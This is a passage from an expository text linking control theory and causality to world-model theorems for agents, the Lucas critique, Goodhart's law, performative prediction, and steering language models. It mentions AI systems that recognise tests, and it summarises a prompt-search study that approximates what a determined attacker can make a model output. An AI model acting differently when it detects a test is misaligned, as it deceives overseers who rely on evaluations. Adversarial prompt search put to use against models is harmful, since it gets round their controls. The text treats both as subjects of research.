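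*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that change the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, which contains the example above, gives a set of conditions for this. The observer must already know which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. The agent must also choose optimally under every shift, whereas the 2024 theorem allows some regret. In the workshop paper's version of the example, the decision influences the variable that corresponds to the hatch. The observer removes this influence by setting that variable from outside, then looks for the switching point as before.

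The first condition is weaker for tasks that unfold over time, though it seems to assume what a controller most needs to know, the effect of its input. The method treats the previous action as one more variable in the environment, so the observer needs to know in advance only the effects that appear within the same time step. If a heater acts on the next reading, the observer could recover the heater's strength without knowing it beforehand.

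The environment's rules must also stay the same from one step to the next. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an irrigation system whose effect on soil moisture disappears in the rainy season because the ground is already saturated. An observer who studied the agent's decisions on two rainy days would conclude that irrigation does not affect moisture.

Even when all the conditions hold, extracting the model can be impractical. The running time of the workshop paper's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 30 yes-or-no variables, one term in the worst-case estimate is about 3 × 10²² steps.

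### Agents that pursue sequences of goals

An agent may also face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. They call a table of these probabilities, or a good approximation to it, a world model.

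A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. For n above 1, an observer can then estimate every transition probability p from the policy alone, with an error of at most

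√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again has the agent place bets. Suppose a heater starts on 70 percent of attempts. The agent must try it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either more than r successful starts or at most r. If r is 6, the first goal is better, with a 65 percent chance. If r is 7, the second is better, with a 62 percent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches goals between r = 6 and r = 7, and the observer can infer that the heater's success rate p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same place, because the worse goal's chance (35 or 38 percent) is far less than nine-tenths of the better one's. More attempts would narrow the range.

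The table gives the largest possible error for a failure rate of 0.1.

| Probability of the effect | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

At depth 101, the possible error for an effect with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem can't rule out that the agent acts as if the effect never happened. An effect with a probability of 0.006, for example, will probably not occur in 100 attempts, so even a perfect agent would bet on the number of occurrences as if the effect were impossible.

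A competent agent may therefore know nothing about a heater that catches fire once in a thousand uses. It may also know more than the bound requires, but its success at ordinary tasks is no evidence that it does. Reducing the possible error for the 1 percent effect to half a percentage point would take a depth of 881.

Depth matters more than reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) at depth 1,001 has a possible error of 0.071 for an effect with a probability of 0.5. That error is slightly smaller than the more reliable agent's at depth 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

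The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If a heater's high setting is more likely than its low setting to warm the room at the next step, such an agent chooses the high setting, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can contain no information about the transition probabilities, by constructing one that is optimal whatever those probabilities are.

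They also ran experiments in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those trained on longer records were competent at deeper goals. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does. This suggests the result doesn't depend on uniform competence, although 20 states is again very few.

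Coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose a lamp on the heater comes on in the same time step as the room warms. An agent that knows the transition probabilities knows how often the two happen together after each action, but not whether the warmth turns on the lamp or the lamp warms the room. The agent can still plan for any goal involving warmth and the lamp. But if a guest unscrews the lamp, the agent must know which causes the other to predict whether the room will still warm up.

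### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent can choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet an observer can learn nothing from its choices.

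The new bound is looser. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, it allows an error of up to 0.12 for an effect with a probability of 0.5, and up to 0.049 for one with a probability of 0.01, which is almost five times the probability itself. Cifuentes also proves that if an agent doesn't randomize, an observer can recover the model from simpler goals with only two alternatives each, and the error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

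The extension to hidden states holds even in environments where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent's only real decision is its first action, when it must choose the more likely of two outcomes. After that, it can wander at random until it happens to complete the required sequence, and it may never detect that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

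The result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the policy. This matters for any controller with incomplete measurements. In the earlier example of a heater that gives off fumes, an agent whose goals concern only thermometer readings doesn't need to encode anything about the fumes.

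### Planning when the change is unknown

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study an agent that has to find out what has changed, whereas the agent in the 2024 theorem already knows. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard description of a task in which the agent sees only part of the state. One of their examples is a delivery rover that learned to drive in a mild climate and now works somewhere with different friction and visibility.

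The rover starts with a causal model of its original environment and a list of possible interventions. It keeps a joint belief about the present state and the intervention, since each observation depends on both, and updates this belief by Bayes' rule. As in dual control, an action can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that this extra uncertainty preserves a property that standard planning methods rely on. The expected result of any fixed plan is an average over the possible combinations of state and intervention, weighted by the agent's belief. For a limited number of future steps, the value of the best plan is therefore the largest of these averages. Existing methods still apply, but they require more computation. With 1,000 states and 50 possible interventions, the belief covers 50,000 combinations.

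A controller cannot always tell from its observations which intervention has occurred. Suppose a fair coin begins to land heads three-quarters of the time. Something might be turning half of the tails into heads, or it might be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both mechanisms produce the same results with a fair coin, but with a coin that always lands heads, the first would give heads every time and the second only half the time. The rover also depends on its original causal graph being right, because the framework takes that graph as given.

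### Containing a model and using it

In these theorems, an agent contains a model of the world if an observer can calculate the model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that this doesn't establish that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. The term "world model" is also loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), researchers apply it to systems as different as learned simulators and video generators, and one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

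The betting agent, for example, could store the instruction to bet on freezing whenever q is above 5/7 without storing the 70 percent risk anywhere. The observer would still recover that figure by doing the division.

Such instructions could satisfy either proof without covering every goal. For each transition probability, the 2025 proof requires competence at only n goals, and Cifuentes's proof likewise requires a number of goals proportional to the depth. A short list of stored answers could therefore be enough, even if the agent failed at every other goal. A truly general agent plausibly couldn't rely on such a list, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth for any agent to store an answer to each. It would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, presumably a model, but the proofs don't establish this.

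Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Li and colleagues of a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in the training data. This is good evidence that the network used the representation. But a world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem must also predict how actions change the state, which a representation of the present board does not do.

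Failing to extract a model from an agent's choices is not evidence that the agent lacks one. The agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its choices would then mislead an observer.

### How an agent without the model must fail

The 2024 theorem is most useful to a designer in its contrapositive form. If an agent's policy doesn't encode a sufficiently accurate causal model of the variables that affect its score, its regret exceeds the limit under at least one intervention in the set. This holds for any architecture and training method.

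Suppose two agents can see the loft hatch before they bet. One has the correct model, and the other has the model in which a frozen pipe leads someone to shut the hatch. On ordinary nights they place identical bets and win 80 percent of the time. Then someone bolts the hatch shut, and both agents know it. The first agent bets on freezing and wins 70 percent of the time. In the second agent's model, the position of a bolted hatch is unrelated to whether the pipe freezes, so the agent uses the overall risk of 40 percent, bets against freezing and wins 30 percent of the time. Its regret is 0.4, and more records from ordinary nights would not have reduced it. Imitators that confuse causes with correlates fail in the same way.

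If the records fit both directions of the arrow, no training method can guarantee low regret in both kinds of house. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the problem of adapting to new conditions. A little of the right data can solve it. For example, the designer could heat the pipe on some nights and watch the hatch. If the residents don't use the hatch differently on those nights, the reversed model is wrong.

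The contrapositive implies that a damaging change exists, but doesn't identify it or give its probability. To find it, the designer can list the causal models that fit the training data and look for an intervention under which they recommend different decisions. Bolting the hatch is such an intervention, and a few nights with it bolted would expose the second agent. A rare event may never occur in ordinary testing, so the designer has to cause or simulate it. This shows how the agent responds to the event, but not whether the agent correctly estimates how often it happens.

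These results are consistent with the success of simple feedback. The thermostat works with a wide range of heaters without encoding which one it has, but it only keeps the error bounded, and its regret can be large. It also receives a new measurement after every action, whereas the agent in the 2024 theorem must choose well immediately.

A designer who can't supply the causal model can therefore accept a larger regret, restrict the agent to conditions where the known gaps in its model don't matter, or let it learn after the change. The last option incurs regret until the agent has learned enough. That may be acceptable if a room stays cold for an hour, but not if a pipe bursts on the first night.

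## Controlling people and institutions that respond to the controller

People, unlike heaters, often change how they behave when the controller changes its rule. Suppose the manager of a block of flats runs the central heating with a gain of 0.25, so that each step removes a quarter of the temperature error. The tenants find this too slow and switch on portable heaters, which remove another quarter. The manager knows that b = 1, sees in the records that half of each error carries over to the next step, and correctly concludes that a = 0.75. From this model, the manager predicts that a gain of 0.5 would leave only a quarter of each error. But when the central heating responds faster, the tenants put their heaters away. This raises a to 1, so half of each error still carries over.

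The manager's estimate was correct until the gain changed. The model was structurally wrong because it had no arrow from the controller's gain to the number a. When people anticipate or adjust to a controller, its policy becomes a cause of the relations that the designer measured.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy. Economists in the 1970s fitted models to past data and then used them to simulate other policies, keeping the models' parameters fixed. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the parameters summarize the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. He proposed writing the economy as

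y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy input, such as a tax rate, and e is a random shock. The parameters λ describe the rule the government uses to set x, and θ describes how people behave. A new rule changes x directly, but it also changes θ.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, capital costs a firm 14 percent a year, and the machine loses 15 percent of its value each year. Using it for a year then costs $29, which is $114 for the purchase and interest minus the $85 the machine is still worth.

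A permanent credit of 10 percent lowers the price to $90, but it also lowers the value of used machines by 10 percent, so the yearly cost falls only to $26.10. If the credit lasts one year, the firm buys at $90 and owns a machine worth $85 a year later, so the cost falls to $17.60. Firms that expect a credit next year have a reason to wait, because the credit will lower the value of any machine they buy now. The table applies Lucas's formula to three policies, omitting the tax on profits, which affects all three in the same proportion.

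| How the credit operates | Yearly cost while it is off | Yearly cost while it is on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| Off and on in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the capital firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost. The standard estimates treated every credit as permanent, so they would understate the effect of switching on the credit by a factor of about 4.5 in the second case and 7 in the third. Lucas expected both factors to be somewhat smaller if firms took more than a year to adjust.

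He made a similar argument about inflation. Suppliers see the price of their own product but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. They treat part of any unexpected rise as specific to their product and produce more, so output rises with inflation in past data. If the government raises average inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it and output doesn't increase. The relation also weakens if policy becomes erratic. When general and relative prices vary equally, suppliers treat half of an unexpected rise as specific to their product. If the standard deviation of general prices doubles, they treat only a fifth that way.

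This argument holds even when data are plentiful and free of confounding. Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short term, but this success was no evidence of how the economy would behave under another policy rule. He concluded that economists can predict the effects of a policy only if it follows a rule that people understand, so policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

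### How much the relations have shifted

Lucas's logic shows that estimated relations can change with policy, but not by how much. Several economists found that the US Federal Reserve's rule for setting interest rates had changed over recent decades, while models based only on past values of output, inflation and interest rates seemed stable. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked whether both findings could be true in an economy where people look ahead.

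His simplest model gives a formula for the share of the output gap (output above or below its sustainable level) that carries over to the next period. This share corresponds to *a* in the room example. The table shows its value under two interest-rate rules, which differ by roughly as much as the estimated US rules did.

| How much people look ahead | Carry-over with a weak response to inflation and output | Carry-over with a strong response |
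|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A little | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Moderately | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Almost entirely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The two middle rows use weights within the range other researchers had estimated, and their shifts are modest. Rudebusch then generated artificial data from an estimated forward-looking model in which the policy rule changed as it had in the United States. When he fitted a backward-looking model to these data, its parameters usually appeared stable. An earlier study by Lindé had found significant shifts, but Rudebusch objected that its model described the economy's movements poorly.

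Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the usual tests for stability are too weak because they assume that random errors stay the same size after the policy changes. In their model, the Federal Reserve's stronger response to inflation from the early 1980s changed the relations but also made the errors smaller, so the tests missed the change. When they allowed the error size to differ, they found breaks in both simulated and actual US data.

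Together, these studies suggest that the relations did shift, but that a moderate change of policy may not shift them much. A test can detect a break too small to matter and miss a large one. Both simulations assume that people look ahead, so only actual data can show whether real households and firms did. Rudebusch's finding applies only to policy changes of the size seen in the past, so a designer considering a more radical policy can't rely on it.

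Models that derive behaviour from people's goals and expectations may not escape the problem either. Hurtado, an economist at the Banco de España, calculated that if a standard model of this kind had been estimated during the 1970s, its parameters would have shifted markedly. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a more basic objection by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, that Lucas's strategy for evaluating policy is open to his own critique. Some economists add that people who have seen rules change will assign probabilities to future rules, so they will have partly expected an apparent change of rule.

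### Goodhart's law as a causal problem

A controller can also destroy a useful relation between variables by acting on one of them, even if nobody anticipates the policy. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several reasons for this. Selecting the highest scores also selects measurement errors, and extreme scores may lie outside the range where the relation holds. In "causal Goodhart", the regulator's intervention breaks the relation between the goal and the metric that stands in for it.

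Suppose a landlord wants warm flats but tracks something easier to measure. The table shows the causal graph for each of Manheim and Garrabrant's three causal cases, before and after the landlord intervenes.

| Case | Graph before | Graph after |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a shared cause | dry windows ← insulation → warm flat | landlord → insulation; dry windows ← insulation → warm flat |
| Acting on an intermediary | warm flat → few phone calls → few recorded complaints | landlord → few phone calls → few recorded complaints; warm flat |
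| Manipulating the metric | dry windows ← insulation → warm flat | landlord → dry windows; insulation → warm flat |

In the first case, the landlord insulates every flat to the same standard. The flats become warmer, but dry windows no longer show which ones are warmest. If insulation had accounted for half the variation in both dryness and warmth, the correlation between them would fall from 0.5 to zero, and choosing flats by their windows would be no better than choosing at random.

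The other two interventions improve the metrics without warming the flat. Making the complaints line hard to reach reduces complaints, and sending someone to wipe the windows makes them dry. Both actions break the causal link between the metric and the state of the flat. An indicator can still measure an action's success if the action affects the indicator only through the goal. Complaints are therefore a reasonable measure of a new boiler, but not of a new telephone system, which changes how easy it is to complain.

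A regulator can cause such a collapse without misunderstanding anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which slow the wind that made a site attractive. Incentives make the problem harder to foresee. If the landlord pays caretakers for dry windows, they may discover on their own that they can wipe them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator left out of its model because it had never varied, and the reward gives the agent a reason to vary it.

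The same structure can appear when a program learns to score the quality of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The program may therefore learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting answers by score then produces longer answers that are no better.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

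Even a forecast can act as an input if people respond to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that performative predictions need not involve manipulation or deceit, since drivers who follow a forecast of the fastest route can congest it.

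The usual response is to retrain the model on new data. Suppose a website publishes a forecast θ of the average rent per square metre, and landlords consult it when they set rents. The actual average is 10 + eθ, where e is the strength of their response. Each new forecast equals the average that the previous forecast produced:

θ(t+1) = 10 + e θ(t)

| Response e | Successive forecasts, starting at 0 | Result |
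|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at 6.67 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 | Grows without limit |

The response e plays the same role as the bracket in the thermostat's closed loop. If e is between −1 and 1, retraining settles at θ = 10/(1 − e). With e = 1.2, this formula gives −50, which is impossible for a rent. Even if rents could be negative, retraining would move away from −50 after any deviation.

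Perdomo and colleagues derive a general condition for repeated retraining to converge, using three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The number γ is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β. It converges to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. For squared error in the rent example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of e, so the condition again requires the size of e to be less than 1.

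An abrupt response violates the condition no matter how small the typical effect is. Suppose a road jams whenever the published probability of a jam is below one half, and stays clear otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest day will alternate forever between predicting a probability of 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that a stable model may not exist.

### Why a stable forecast may not be a good outcome

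With e = 0.5, the rent forecast of 20 is exactly right, but tenants pay twice as much as they would if the forecast had no effect, and retraining does not detect this. Similarly, the bank's prediction of default can be accurate because the interest rate it charged caused the default. A stable model predicts well under the conditions it helps create, but those conditions may be bad.

Stability doesn't even guarantee the smallest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, the stable forecast for one type of toss is 64 percent, and the coin then lands heads 64 percent of the time. A forecast of 75 percent is overconfident, since it raises the true chance only to 67.5 percent, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because it makes the coin more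 predictable. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable model and the model with the lowest prediction error must be close together if ε is small, but the proof doesn't cover the welfare of the people affected.

A good outcome can also make a forecast wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a public employment service that predicts who will be unemployed for a long time and offers those people training. If the training works, many of them find jobs and the predictions fail, so a designer who judged the system only by accuracy would count this success against it. The paper derives limits on prediction error when people respond this way and illustrates them with data from the German public employment service.

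Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated how applicants would respond, so their results don't show whether retraining would settle with real applicants.

### Options for the designer

One option is to model the response, which requires knowing what people want, how much money or effort their alternatives take, and what they believe about the policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early method, which re-runs existing economic models with expectations that adjust to each proposed rule for money growth. In machine learning, the designer might assume that loan applicants change their records whenever the benefit outweighs the expense and effort. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts such models of people's interests with performative prediction, which assumes only that the response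 is smooth. A detailed model can predict the response to an untried policy, but only if its assumptions about people are right.

Another option is to experiment with the policy. Adding random variation to the input shows its effect under the present rule, but not how people would behave under a new one. To learn that, the designer has to vary the rule, and people have to believe the new rule will last. Suppose a government tests the tax credit for one year and firms know it will then end. The yearly cost of a machine falls by $11.40, four times as much as under a permanent credit, so the trial would greatly overstate the permanent effect. AI systems that recognise tests create a similar difficulty.

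Two rounds of retraining can be enough to estimate the strength of the response to a forecast. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that if the response is linear and constant, its strength, e, is the ratio of two successive changes in the forecast. The forecasts 0, 10 and 22 changed by 10 and then 12, so e is 1.2. The designer can then calculate where the process leads instead of letting it run. But Hardt points out that successive changes no longer isolate the response when conditions vary over time. For example, if rents rise by one unit for another reason between the two rounds, the last forecast is 23 and the estimate of e is 1.3.

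The designer can also choose a rule that works for many responses, as in robust control. Hardt does this by adding a penalty δ on large predictions, which changes the rent forecast to

θ(t+1) = (10 + e θ(t))/(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, retraining settles for any e between −2 and 2, so the designer only needs to know that the response falls within that range. But the penalty makes the forecast inaccurate. For e = 1.2, it settles at 12.5 while the actual average is 25. Publishing double the calculated figure would cancel the penalty, because landlords respond to the published figure.

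The penalty is more useful if the designer only needs a ranking. If every district responds with the same strength, the forecasts are all too low by the same factor and their order is correct. If the strengths differ, the order can be wrong. For example, a district with an underlying rent of 10 and e = 1.2 gets a forecast of 12.5, while one with an underlying rent of 12 and e = 0.5 gets 8.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) presents a method that requires no limit on the response, or any other assumption about how people respond. The method retrains repeatedly and then picks at random among the resulting models, which approaches stability on average. The road example shows why this can work. If the first forecast is 0 and each later forecast is the average of all outcomes so far, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and they approach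 one half. The road then jams on about half of all days, as forecast. To reduce jams, the designer would need a toll, another road or some other input that changes how many people drive.

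## Controlling a language model's behaviour by feedback

The developer of a language model can read every number in the model, change any of them and rerun the computation. A bank has no such access to the applicants who respond to its interest rate. A language model is therefore easier to experiment on than a room or an economy, but the developer still has to work out how the numbers affect behaviour.

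A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inside the model, each token is represented as a long list of numbers, called activations. A series of layers transforms these lists one after another. The model's weights, which are learned during training, determine what each layer does.

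### Three plants in one model

People can influence a language model by choosing its prompt, altering its activations while it runs, or training it on ratings of its answers. The plant, meaning the part of the system being controlled, is different for each method.

| | Choosing the prompt | Altering activations | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The model with fixed weights | One pass through the layers | The model and its training procedure |
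| State | The text so far | The activations at the present layer | The weights |
| Input | The text the user adds | Numbers added to the activations | The change made to the weights |
| Measurement | A score for the answer, such as its formality | The strength of some feature in the activations | A score from a program that imitates the raters |
| Disturbance | Random choice of tokens | Differences between prompts | Random choice of training examples |
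| One step | One turn of conversation | One layer | One update |

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, writes a toy version of the training column as

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of weights, u is the update and ξ is the noise from the random choice of examples. The output y is a measure of behaviour, such as a toxicity score, and v is further noise. Perrier assumes that the designer knows c, which converts weights into behaviour, but nobody knows c for a real model.

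The causal chain runs from the input to some internal quantity, then to behaviour, and finally to effects in the world. The developer knows the computation exactly. If z(k) stands for the activations at layer k, an added input u(k) gives

z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k)

where φₖ is the layer's own calculation. One unit of input adds exactly one unit to the next state, as in the Xie–Guo plant, and here the developer also knows the function. But the computation doesn't reveal which combination of activations stands for toxicity, or whether changing it would make the answers less toxic. The last link is even less certain. A program can score an answer as polite, but no calculation inside the model shows what readers will do with the advice in it.

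### Which outputs a prompt can produce

An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) called a model controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting text that almost certainly leads to it within a limited number of steps. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences because they thought it made such results hard to use in practice.

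"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested whether a short prompt placed before a Wikipedia passage could make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. A program searched for such prompts on three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. With prompts of up to ten tokens, it succeeded at least 97 percent of the time when the chosen token was the one that really came next in the passage. For the 75 tokens that were most likely without a prompt, it succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely continuations the most likely.

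These figures are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also concern a single token, so they are weak evidence about controlling a whole answer.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers and ordinary requests. They asked a model for a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1, measured the story's formality with a separate program, and told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured scores. They repeated this for up to five turns.

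Their method divides the possible scores into N intervals and samples requests at random. To find every interval that at least a fraction p of requests reach, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

the larger of N and log(δ/N)/log(1 − p)

With ten intervals and both p and δ at 0.05, 104 samples are enough, whatever the model's size or design. But an output that one request in a thousand produces has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 104 samples. The method therefore describes what a typical user can obtain, while the search by Bhargava and colleagues comes closer to what a determined attacker can. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their guarantees don't apply if the set of requests, the opening texts or the scoring program changes.

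A formality level counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90 percent of opening texts. Without examples in the request, none of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) could reach every level within five turns, and all three tended to be too formal. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every level by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

A model that can produce every level of formality may still not produce the level requested. For example, a model that answered every request for formality u with a story of formality 1 − u would cover the whole range but be wrong by 0.5 on average. With examples, Qwen3-4B's typical error was 0.09. Without them, even a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed by about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for choosing a level at random. Results also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was poor at hitting a formality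 level but almost perfect at producing a string of a given length.

Feedback widened the range of controllable levels over the turns, but it also caused strong overshoots. Suppose a user asks for 0.5, receives 0.8, says that this is too formal, and then receives 0.1. The model has corrected an error of 0.3 by 0.7. In the thermostat's terms, bk is 2.3, which is above the limit of 2, so repeating the same response would make the swings grow. In this example the sign of the effect is right but its strength is wrong, and the strength differs between models and opening texts. Feedback therefore corrected this parametric error only partly.

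### Steering with a fixed vector

Activation steering changes the model's internal activations rather than its prompt. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and average the activations for each set. The difference between the averages is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should shift the text from one kind towards the other.

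Suppose the relevant feature has an average strength of 4 in toxic prompts and 8 in harmless ones, and the steering vector always adds 4. A prompt that starts at 2 ends at 6, which is too low, and one that starts at 7 ends at 11, which is too high. The method works in open loop because it doesn't measure the feature's strength in each prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that practitioners choose the multiple of the vector by ad hoc tuning. If it is too small, behaviour hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model performs worse. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead vary the strength according to how typical each input's activations are, and report coherent text without the collapse that excessive steering can cause.

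Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret common steering methods as proportional control, with the layers as time steps and the difference between the two averages as the error r(k). They add an integral and a derivative term:

u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The integral term works like the thermostat's running total. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it cancels only the part of a lasting disturbance that the input can reach through the layers. The derivative term reduces the overshoot that the integral term causes.

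On Gemma2-2B, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.51 percent, compared with 0.68 percent for the same kind of steering without the extra terms. On Llama3-8B, it cut the share from 5.80 to 0.72 percent, compared with 1.21 percent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

But the error in this formula is an average over training prompts. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that the method is effectively open loop because it calculates its signals in advance. The integral term removes a lasting error from the average prompt during design, but it can't react during use to a prompt that differs from that average.

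### Steering with live feedback

Skifstad and colleagues close the loop while the model is writing. At each layer, their controller measures the strength β of the feature in the current activations, compares it with a target β*, and adds

u = (β* − β) K v

where v is the direction of the feature and K is a table of gains. With a target of 8 and the simplest possible gains, the prompt at 2 would receive a push of 6 and the one at 7 a push of 1.

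The gains come from a linear-quadratic regulator, which needs a model of how a change at one layer affects the later ones. The layers are nonlinear, so the method approximates each by its response to small changes around an average prompt. Calculating the gains only once, from this approximation, saves time but introduces a parametric error, because the response differs between prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the main directions of these responses had a similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, that reached about 0.8 between arbitrary prompts in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, it was only about 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject.

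The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic in their tests. "PID" stands for proportional, integral and derivative control.

| Model | No steering | Difference of averages | PID, calculated in advance | PID with live feedback | Optimal control with live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
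| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Optimal control reduced toxicity by a factor of 23 to 43. In these tests, integral and derivative terms calculated in advance gave no consistent advantage. This weakens the earlier result, although rivals may tune a method less well than its inventors. Of the four methods in the table, only the two with live feedback worked on Qwen. Another fixed vector reduced toxicity on Qwen to 0.16 percent without live feedback, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 79 to 61, whereas optimal control kept the score at 78.5. Feedback's main benefit here was that it reduced toxicity by a similar amount with much less damage to the model.

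These results suggest that measuring the feature at every layer compensates for much of the error in the linear model. Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the feature can deviate from its target, given the size of the approximation errors. The limit applies only to the feature's value inside the language model, so it does not guarantee that the text is safe.

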